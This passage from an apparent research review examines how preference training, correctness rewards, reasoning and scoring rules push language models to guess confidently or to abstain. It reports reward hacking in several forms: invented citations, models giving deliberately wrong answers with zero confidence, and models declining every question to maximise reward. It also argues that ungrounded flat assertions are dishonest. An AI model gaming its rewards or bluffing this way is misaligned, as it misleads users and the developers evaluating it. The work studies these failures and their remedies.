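In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who doesn't know a birthday may prefer a definite date to "I don't know". Suppose raters check the facts in one comparison out of five and otherwise choose the definite answer. They will then choose a confident mistake over "I don't know" four times out of five. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that training on human preferences can favour what people want to hear over the truth, but it gives no data.

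Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested for this effect in citations, since an invented reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check it. Naboulsi preregistered the predictions and put 900 questions to three open models, each at four stages of training. On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated chance that a reply contained a bad citation (one that was invented or didn't support the claim) rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% at the end of post-training. Across all questions, asking for at least two citations raised the rate from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models. The rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in models that had only been pretrained, but those models seldom cited anything.

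These results don't show that raters caused the problem. The steepest rise came when developers trained the models on examples of good answers, before any preference training. That stage uses no rewards, so the models may have learned to add citations by imitating those examples. Naboulsi also built an automatic scorer that used only surface features, such as the number of citations, and it rated the later models' output higher 86% of the time. A careless rater might do the same, but the scorer is not evidence of what real raters do. Naboulsi had also registered a prediction that, if rewards were the cause, the rise would be steepest for the little-cited works, and it wasn't. The paper's answer to the question in its title is "possibly, but not proven", because the models may have been following the instruction to cite sources.

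However, in Tülu 3, one of the same model families, preference training didn't generally teach the model to guess. Kirichenko and colleagues found that for most kinds of unanswerable question, abstention tended to improve both when developers trained the model on examples and when they trained it on preferences. The main exception was questions with missing context, where abstention fell sharply after the training on examples.

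### Rewards for correct answers

Tülu did get worse at abstaining in the next stage, which rewarded answers that an automatic check marked correct. Developers widely use such rewards for subjects like maths, where a program can compare an answer with the solution.

The arithmetic of a common training method, which Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, shows how this can favour guessing. The model answers the same question several times. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

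A = (r − μ)/σ,

where r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard question. One is a lucky guess, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". If only the correct answer earns 1, μ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33. The lucky guess has an advantage of about 2.65, and the other seven attempts have −0.38 each. Training therefore reinforces the guess and discourages abstention exactly as much as error. If all eight attempts had failed to find the answer, every reward would have been 0 and the group would have had no effect, so the abstentions would have gained nothing from being the better choice.

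Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models by rewarding correct answers to about 40,000 maths problems. Each problem came with a note that the model could reply "I don't know". This training could cut the rate at which a model declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B declined at most 1% of the questions in each of three sets of unanswerable questions, including one about general facts rather than maths.

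The researchers also trained a second version of each model, replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those. The second version of Llama declined 70% to 79% of the questions in the same three sets. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed on the maths questions, so this training may work only if the model can recognise that information is missing.

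### Reasoning and abstention

Developers often train reasoning models with rewards of this kind. Kirichenko and colleagues released AbstentionBench in June 2025 and reported that reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average. The benchmark covers 20 models and 20 datasets, but that figure comes only from comparing DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B.

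Developers trained both of those reasoning models to imitate worked solutions from other models, not by rewarding their answers. Rewards therefore can't have directly caused the drop, although the solutions may carry habits that the models that wrote them learned from rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With longer reasoning, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed about the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

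Later studies mostly support the finding. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families and found that the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. Their statistical test measured the gap between a model's performance on answerable and unanswerable questions, so part of the difference could come from reasoning models doing better on the answerable ones. On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but they usually kept going.

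In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same model, because two versions of a model can differ in many other ways. They asked about features added to the video game *Minecraft* after the cut-off for the documents the models could search, and checked whether the features might have appeared in any model's training data. When the models had no documents to search, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly raised it in none. With documents, the effect varied from model to model.

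Most of the abstentions lost when reasoning was switched on became denials that the feature existed. When Thakur and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B how much protection copper horse armour gives, the model, with reasoning on, replied that there is no such item, so it gives none. The item exists and gives 4 points. Counting such denials as abstentions would change the finding about reasoning, but the researchers were right not to count them, because "there is no such item" is a verdict, and the model had no evidence for it.

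Other tests show smaller or less regular effects:

- In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 24.2% of psychiatric cases too early when it did no reasoning. The rate was 18.9% with 128 tokens of reasoning and 23.2% with 2,048.
- In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), GPT-5.4 models declined fewer unsuitable instructions to a robot at higher reasoning levels.
- In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), reasoning made Qwen models slightly less likely to decline medical questions.

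Rewards during training can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can abstain less when it reasons for longer. Those rewards may have trained the model to use its reasoning to find an answer even when it should abstain, but these tests don't show that.

The effect on factual accuracy is even less clear. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no well-matched comparison in which a single change improved a model's reasoning but made it less reliable about facts. In one study of 12 pairs of models, all four that were trained on examples and then with rewards improved on two sets of factual questions, while all three that were trained only with rewards got worse on one of the sets.

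### Is the architecture to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that confident guesses come from the transformer, the design behind most language models, rather than from incentives. A transformer continues text by following patterns among words, and in their view nothing in it detects when those patterns stop matching the world. It has to produce some continuation, so where its training text is thin it produces a plausible one. Rewards might make false statements less frequent, but they couldn't give the model a way to detect gaps in its knowledge.

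Their evidence comes from a program they call a Licensing Oracle, which compares each answer with a structured database and blocks any that the database doesn't support. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, it let no false answers through. They also report that the model still gave false answers when prompts or further training allowed it to abstain.

The database check's success follows almost directly from its design, since only an error in the database or its rules could let a false answer through. It shows that an outside check works where somebody has already recorded the facts. The experiment bypassed incentives instead of varying them, so it doesn't show that they are harmless.

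A transformer can decline to answer, because "I can't tell" is a piece of text like any other. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions in SimpleQA, and its abstentions were a fairly good sign that it lacked the answer. It was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only about 9% of the extra ones it answered when told that errors carried no penalty. This is evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that such an abstention is only a learned phrase, unconnected to any knowledge or ignorance. Liu and colleagues also trained probes on models' activations and found information there about whether a problem had a solution.

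Kalai and colleagues' theorems apply to models of any design, and they also imply that errors arise in pretraining, before anyone scores an answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that a poor design can add errors, such as miscounting letters because the model reads text in larger pieces. The remaining disagreement is over whether later training can teach a model to decline when it should. Song and colleagues' results suggest that it can to a large extent, though not perfectly and not in every model.

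### One remedy or several

Errors with different causes might need different remedies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes distinguishing two causes by asking a model the same question in several wordings. If some wording produces the right answer, the model has the information but uses it inconsistently, and a better prompt may be enough. If none does, the model probably lacks the information or can't reach it, and needs an outside source or more training.

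Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, agrees that the causes differ but argues for a shared remedy, making systems able to decline when their confidence is too low. Ravikumar draws on three findings. First, *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that training models to reason, even on maths alone, makes them more likely to call software tools that aren't available. Second, small models that had to remove sensitive material from their answers cut so much that little of use remained. Third, a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues states that a system that always answers, and that treats reworded versions of a question consistently, must make infinitely many errors on certain kinds of problem, including some in arithmetic.

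The three findings are only loosely related. Removing sensitive material is a policy choice, so the second finding is closer to refusal than to abstention, and Ravikumar would leave it to separate safety tests. Ravikumar also grants that current models lack the consistency the theorem assumes. The case for a shared remedy is strongest when a model lacks a fact or a tool. When a different wording would have produced the right answer, declining prevents an error but also withholds an answer the model could have given.

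Ravikumar also argues that models can't become fully reliable until benchmarks stop giving abstention a score of zero. Developers have already improved abstention through post-training, without new benchmarks, but Ravikumar thinks this helps where a model recognises its own uncertainty and probably not where it is confidently wrong. Ravikumar presents the argument as a conjecture, and says that reducing errors below 10% on a suitable test of abstention through post-training alone would count against it.

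New scoring rules may not help much with errors the model is confident about either, such as the popular misconception about body heat. They would help only if training on penalised mistakes also lowered the model's confidence in claims of that kind.

### Incentives and causes

The proof about accuracy scores shows which behaviour the scores reward, but not that any particular model guesses for that reason. Ravikumar distinguishes two ways this incentive could affect a model. Developers can use a benchmark's questions and scoring as rewards in training, which changes the model directly. They can also use benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to release.

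Experimental evidence supports the first route. In Song and colleagues' study, models that started out the same learned to guess or to decline depending on the problems and rewards used in their training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the size of the reward for abstaining shifts the balance between accuracy and errors. But *The Reasoning Trap* links the increase in calls to unavailable tools more closely to reasoning itself than to reward-based training in general.

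The evidence for the second route is indirect. Developers do publicise these scores. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave results for several tests of the kind that Kalai and colleagues surveyed. The experiment with repeated answers shows what a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose, but not that any developer rejected a remedy for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so the incentive doesn't always determine which models developers release.

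Yu and colleagues think the evidence supports the idea that rewards favour answering, but say that the decisive experiment is still missing. Researchers would randomly assign copies of one pretrained model to different rewards, keeping the training problems, the amount of training and the final test the same. They would repeat this several times to allow for chance, and count needless abstentions as well as wrong answers. If copies that earned nothing for declining guessed more than copies that earned something for it, the difference in rewards would be the cause, at least for models of that size and type. Song and colleagues came close to this design, but they changed some of the problems along with the rewards.

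## Rewards and scores that make declining worthwhile

When a test counts only accuracy, a guess always scores at least as well as "I can't tell". Developers can change this in the tests they use to compare models and in the rewards they use to train them. The simplest change to a test is an **open rubric**, a statement in the prompt of how the test scores errors and abstentions. Exams have long taken off marks for wrong answers, and students who know this can decide when to guess. Tests of language models usually leave the scoring out of the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose adding it to popular existing tests, because a separate test for hallucinations attracts less attention.

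### Stating the penalty in the question

An open rubric can take two forms. In the first, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. In the second, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns 0.75. Under both, answering is worthwhile above a confidence of 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each score in the second form and dividing by 0.25 gives the first. Kalai and colleagues used the second because it is easier to understand, and a small comparison suggested that the two worked about equally well.

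They then repeated their SimpleQA experiment with the rubric stated in the prompt. Without the rubric, making a model decline when its two answers disagreed had lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%). The table shows the scores per 100 questions with the rubric.

| Model | L = 0, no check | L = 0, with check | L = 1, no check | L = 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
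| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

The check now raised every score, so a developer who wanted a high score would have a reason to adopt it. At L = 0, however, the rubric called for a best guess, so each model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. The small gains in that column come from the second attempt, not from abstention.

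Stating the rubric also changed the scores even when the check wasn't used. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 46% when the prompt asked for a best guess, so its ordinary accuracy understated what it could answer. At L = 1, stating the rubric raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22.

The models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. All four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9 without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

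In other tests, models barely responded to a stated penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in school maths, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions, and their error rates hardly changed as the penalty rose. The type of question may explain the difference. A model may notice that it doesn't recognise an obscure name, but with a maths problem it usually works through a series of steps and reaches some answer. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

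Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. An open rubric tests whether a model can follow a stated threshold, but not whether it can infer the stakes without one. Inventing a meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than inventing a lift's weight limit, and a model should account for this difference without being told to. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated penalties suited to each question could measure this ability, although people would have to agree on how bad each mistake is.

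### Rewards for abstention in training

Developers can also use these scores as training rewards: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstention and −L for an error. In the earlier example, a model made eight attempts at a hard question, with one lucky guess, five errors and two replies of "I don't know". When only correct answers received a reward, the abstentions and the errors both had an advantage of −0.38, so training discouraged them equally. With L = 1, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, which gives the abstentions an advantage of 0.71, the errors −0.71 and the lucky guess 2.12.

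Training still reinforces the lucky guess most, because it earns the same reward as an answer the model knew. But training now also makes "I don't know" more likely and errors less likely. If none of the eight attempts is correct, training still makes abstaining more likely, whereas the old reward would have had no effect.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward with L = 1 to train Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents to read. The table compares the trained model with the same model before this training and with a version rewarded only for accuracy.

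| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5 | −82 |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 21 | −58 |
| Penalised for errors | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37 | −2 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, since both versions were trained on the same questions. Penalising errors reduced correct answers by 3.7 percentage points and wrong ones by 20.1 points, which improves the score at any L above about 0.18. But even the better model would score slightly below zero at L = 3, because about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

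Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 0.5 for abstention, and concluded that it made the model abstain too much because the score at L = 1 was lower. But if a correct answer earns 1, an error −1 and abstention 0.5, answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of 0.75, which is the threshold for L = 3. At L = 3, this version scores about 3, compared with −2 for the version with no reward for abstention, so it was the better choice for the penalty that its reward implied.

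A penalty of 1 also gives a model little reason to decline when there are only two possible answers. Consistent with this, on CRAG questions that offered two candidates, such as which of two things is larger, training cut errors from 39.8% to 16.5% but raised abstentions only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Most of the improvement came from more correct answers.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. These are some of their results for Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of a set of competition maths problems called MATH:

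| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 60 | 35 |

Each of the two penalties in the last columns favours the model trained with it. The most cautious model withheld about 34% of its answers, which is worthwhile only when errors are very serious.

Users can undo some of this caution by asking again. Mohamadi and colleagues gave logic puzzles to a smaller model they had trained with a penalty of 1, repeating each puzzle up to 64 times until the model answered. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The remaining replies, which were mostly wrong, rose from 3% to 7%. If all of them were wrong, repeating the question would raise the average score only when the penalty L is below about 3.75. An operator who has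 set a higher penalty should therefore not let software retry automatically after "I don't know".

### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for every penalty is impractical for a public chatbot. Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained a single model with randomly varying penalties, stating the penalty in each prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. They suspected that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

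*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a possible cause in the formula for the advantage, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group contains six errors and two abstentions. With L = 1, each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each error −0.58. With L = 9, the gap between the rewards is nine times as large, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are the same. The model can't learn from such a group that the prompt with L = 9 called for more caution.

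He and colleagues left out the division, so the abstentions' advantage was 0.75 with L = 1 and 6.75 with L = 9. But prompts with very high penalties could then dominate training, so the researchers multiplied all the rewards for a prompt by a factor that was smaller for higher thresholds. By the end of training, a correct answer earned 1 − t and an error −t, where t is the threshold stated in the prompt. Abstention still earned 0, so the threshold for answering didn't change.

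When they trained Qwen3-4B this way and raised the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the abstention rate was nearly the same at every threshold. This is good evidence that the division can keep the penalty from affecting what the model learns. But the division may not explain the earlier failure, because Mohamadi and colleagues used a method without it for their logic puzzles, and probably for the maths problems too.

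The model also didn't fully meet its targets. At a threshold of 0.9, its answers were right 81% of the time, but a model that judged its confidence accurately would have been right more than 90% of the time. The result shows that one model can adjust its caution to a stated threshold, but a developer would still have to check its accuracy at each setting.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence figure

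Another approach is to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. This requires a **proper scoring rule**, a way of scoring probabilities that gives the best average score for stating the true probability.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.21, while 0.9 has one of 0.25. In general, the average is

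(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

where q is the stated confidence and p is the true probability. This is lowest when q equals p. The plain difference between the confidence and the result isn't a proper scoring rule. It averages 0.42 for a stated confidence of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a stated confidence of 1, so it rewards overconfidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and earns

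R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the reward at two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |
| 0.2 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 | 0 − 0.04 = −0.04 |

High confidence earns more if the answer is right and loses much more if it is wrong. If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest, at p², when the model states confidence p, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. A model that states its confidence honestly earns an average of 0.49 for an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, and 0.09 for one with a 0.3 chance.

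The RLCR reward is closely related to the fixed rewards for abstention. Suppose a designer picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, and the system answers only if its stated confidence is above t. It scores 1 − t if it is right, −t if it is wrong and 0 if it declines. Twice the average of these scores over every threshold equals the RLCR reward, as He and colleagues prove. For a right answer at a confidence of 0.9, for example, the average is 0.495, and twice that is 0.99. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, and the developer can choose one later. The model still answers every question, so the developer needs a separate rule to withhold answers with low confidence.

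Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to make the evidence incomplete. On test questions with both paragraphs present, a model rewarded only for correctness had an expected calibration error of 0.37. RLCR cut this to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy (62.1% instead of 63.0%). It also raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, so confidence now helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

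The reward improved calibration more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its doubts lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Stopping the RLCR model from writing such an analysis raised its calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09.

It isn't clear whether developers should train a model to state its confidence or to decline directly. He and colleagues compared their method with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence, by averaging scores over ten thresholds and eight tests. RLCR scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), and their method scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.261 against 0.236). The RLCR model they tested stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a developer couldn't use it to apply a threshold of 0.95. But a stated confidence lets one answer serve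 users with different thresholds.

### Rewards that favour wrong answers

A proper scoring rule encourages a model to be honest about its answer's chance of being right, but it doesn't by itself encourage good answers. If the only reward is the negative Brier score, an honest model loses 0.21 on average for an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right. It would lose nothing for a nonsense answer with 0% confidence, because that answer is certain to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about tests, noting that a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

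The logarithmic rule has the same weakness. It scores an answer given with confidence q as ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, given with confidence 0.7, loses about 0.61 on average, while a nonsense answer given with confidence 0.01 loses only about 0.01.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* when they trained Qwen2.5 3B with each rule alone on four sets of maths and reading questions. Accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every set, whereas a model rewarded only for correctness got 95% of the easiest maths problems right.

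Adding a reward for correctness solves the problem only if it is large enough. If the model earns 1 for a correct answer and loses k times the squared error, an honest answer earns p(1 − k(1 − p)) on average. With k = 1, as in RLCR, this is never below 0. With k = 2, it is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. With the logarithmic rule and a correctness reward of 1, the same is true whenever p is below about 0.65. Hard questions should therefore suffer most, and they did when Tan and colleagues trained the model on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing:

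| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With double Brier, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. A developer who tested only on easier questions could miss the damage an unsafe reward can do. On the original HotpotQA, the logarithmic version was only about one percentage point less accurate than the correctness-only model. Damani and colleagues also found no collapse there, but the logarithmic reward drove accuracy to zero on an artificial task where even the best answer was usually wrong.

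Some of these "wrong answers" were in effect abstentions. The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which Tan and colleagues counted as an error because their study was about accuracy. That reply could be appropriate in a system that may decline. A false answer with a confidence of 0, however, misleads anyone who reads the answer and ignores the number.

This trick is more limited with true/false claims, but a correctness reward is still needed. Suppose a model must choose a verdict on a claim that has a 0.7 chance of being true. It can answer "true" with a confidence of 0.7 or "false" with a confidence of 0.3. Both answers have an average squared error of 0.21, so the Brier score alone gives the model no reason to choose the more likely verdict. Under RLCR, which also rewards correctness, "true" gets an average reward of 0.49 and "false" gets 0.09.

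### Models that decline everything

Rewarding abstention can also make models decline too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstention on multiple-choice medical questions. A correct answer earned 1 and an error earned −1. Granite, an IBM model with 2 billion parameters, declined no questions when abstention earned −0.5, 78% when it earned 0, and all of them when it earned 0.3. Qwen3-4B declined 41% at 0.3. Its errors fell from 32.5% before training to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences between settings mean little.

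A model can sometimes maximize its reward by declining every question. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above 0.65, and Granite had been right on about 47% of the questions. If its confidence didn't separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones, it could score higher by answering none. The remedy in that case is to improve the model's knowledge or its ranking of answers by how likely they are to be right, rather than to change the reward.

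In other cases, training has gone wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20, and it learned to decline every puzzle, which scores 0. Training had missed a better policy, since a model they had trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 per puzzle at the higher penalty. Early in training, the penalty-10 model also declined 97% of the easy puzzles. That later fell to about 10%, but a developer who had stopped training too early would have thought the reward useless.

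A faulty grader can also lead a model to decline too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked answers in training with a simple rule-based program, the trained model got no questions right and declined about 96% of them. Such a program may reject correct answers worded differently from the expected one, and if it marks most answers wrong, "I don't know" becomes the safest reply.

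Training on examples of "I don't know" has similar risks. Wei and colleagues compared their method with one that trained the model to give this reply to questions it had failed in many attempts. On school maths problems, which were not part of the training, the resulting model declined 91% and got 2% right, while the original model got 83% right.

Conversely, a model that never abstains may not learn to, because rewards can only reinforce replies that the model sometimes gives. On open maths questions, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training, and rewards alone didn't increase this. Jha and colleagues then trained another version, first on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", and then with rewards. Random examples teach a model to use the phrase but don't show it when the phrase is appropriate. This version declined 39%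 of the questions, got 26% wrong and got 35% right. The version trained with rewards alone never declined, and got 34% wrong and 66% right, so it scored better at any L below about 3.9.

### Transfer to new subjects

A model that learns when to decline on one kind of question can still do it badly on another. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA, which it was trained on, but 0.21 on six sets of questions outside its training. That was much better than the 0.46 of the model rewarded only for correctness, but still too large to set a precise confidence threshold for declining. If all of that error were overconfidence, an answer given with 0.9 confidence would have about a 0.7 chance of being correct.

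The model that He and colleagues trained for stated thresholds did worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. Even with 30 billion parameters, its accuracy on the questions it answered was below the target by 0.37 on average. The targets averaged 0.45, so about 9% of its answers were right. When the prompt required it to answer every question, about 8% of its answers were right. The model had learned to decline many of these questions but not to identify the few it could answer.

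Its training questions may explain this, since they were maths problems and HotpotQA questions with paragraphs to read. The model could learn to notice a missing paragraph or an uncertain calculation, but it had little practice at judging whether it remembered a fact. Wei and colleagues got better transfer when they trained models on factual questions without documents and tested them on other factual questions. On one set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B's errors fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its correct answers stayed at about 44%. A developer who wants a system to recognise the limits of its memory should probably include questions that test its memory in the training.

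### Larger models and company disclosures

Most of these training results come from models with between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, which know less and reason less well than leading chatbots. In the largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, Wei and colleagues' training cut errors on CRAG from 26.4% to 17.3%, while correct answers stayed at about 58%. This suggests that the fixed rewards can help larger models too, though Llama 3.3 70B had fewer errors to remove. The models that learned to give wrong answers deliberately or to abstain from every question had no more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently.

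Researchers at Meta helped to write *TruthRL*, and He and colleagues include researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Both groups experimented on openly available models, so their results don't show how either company trains its products. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, tested leading models but didn't train any for this study.

They do cite two documents from leading developers. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Any L above 0 gives that ranking, so the ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a score that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of correct ones, which sets L at 1. That score is for testing a finished model, and a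 company can use it without applying the same penalty in training.

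## What honesty requires when the evidence is inadequate

An error penalty depends only on whether a verdict is wrong, not on how the system reached it. Suppose one system reads a forged bank statement good enough to fool an accountant and answers "true" to the claim that Ashcombe's council paid twice. Another system finds no evidence and answers "true" anyway. If the council paid once, both lose the same number of points. People would judge two humans in these positions differently, since the first made an honest mistake and the second pretended to have evidence.

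The argument that an AI system's confident guess is dishonest runs as follows:

1. A flat assertion, such as "the council paid twice", presents the speaker as having adequate grounds for it.
2. The system has no adequate grounds.
3. The system can represent that it has none, so it could have told the listener.
4. Its assertion therefore misleads the listener in a way that it could have avoided.

An unqualified assertion made without grounds gives the listener the false impression that grounds exist, whatever the speaker's state of mind. It is dishonest rather than mistaken if the speaker can tell that the grounds are missing, which is the hardest part of the argument to establish for a language model.

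### What a flat assertion implies

The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposes in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert something only if they know it. This rule would explain why "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true, and why people challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?" It would also explain why it is improper to tell a friend "Your ticket lost" before hearing the lottery result, even if there were 10,000 tickets and the statement turns out to be true.

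Other philosophers find this rule too strict. Matthew Weiner, in *Must We Know What We Say?* (2005), argues that people should assert only what is true, and gives the example of an experienced naval captain who predicts an attack at nightfall without knowing that it will come. Jennifer Lackey, in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), argues that an assertion has to be reasonable for the speaker to believe, even if the speaker doesn't believe it. Lackey imagines a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because the scientific evidence supports it. The teacher doesn't believe that evolution occurred, and so doesn't know it, but the lesson still seems proper. Lackey's rule is convenient for AI systems because it can be applied without first deciding whether they have beliefs.

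The rules give different results for three verdicts on the Ashcombe claim:

| Verdict | Knowledge rule | Truth rule | Reasonable-belief rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True", a blind guess that happens to be right | Improper | Proper | Improper |
| "False", from a base rate of 0.95, and right | Improper | Proper | Depends on whether odds alone can justify a belief |
| "True", from a convincing forgery, and wrong | Improper | Improper | Proper |

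The dispute matters less to the argument about dishonesty than the table suggests. Weiner accepts that listeners normally expect a speaker to have grounds, and uses that expectation to explain what is wrong with saying "Your ticket lost". So all three accounts allow that a flat assertion suggests that the speaker has grounds, but they disagree over what makes the assertion itself proper. All three can also treat the system with the forged statement as honest, though Williamson would say that it broke the rule but had a good excuse.

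In some settings, an answer doesn't imply that the speaker has good grounds for it. Nobody takes a student's exam answer as a claim to know, and the same is true of a model's answer to a test question that states the penalty for errors. At L = 3, a model with a confidence of 0.76 should answer such a question. If a resident asks the same thing in conversation, an unqualified "true" would suggest much stronger grounds than the model has, and "probably true" would be accurate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* similarly applies its honesty standards to sincere assertions but not to brainstorming or role-play.

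Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice can't replace a hedge because it appears beside every answer, including the reliable ones. Users can learn from it how reliable the answers are in general, but not which ones are guesses.

### Mistake, indifference and deception

A model's memory can provide adequate grounds for a claim, as it usually does for national capitals. A model has no comparable record of success on claims about an Ashcombe invoice. Showing that a system has no grounds therefore requires evidence about its reliability on claims of that kind, and a missing citation isn't enough.

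An AI system can recognize that it lacks grounds for a verdict in some cases but not in others. A model that has learned a popular misconception, such as the one about body heat, may have no information that would reveal the problem, so its wrong verdict is an honest mistake. By contrast, a model may search for a document, receive an error message and then write as though it had read the document. The error message is in the text the model is working from, so we can establish that it had the information without examining its internals.

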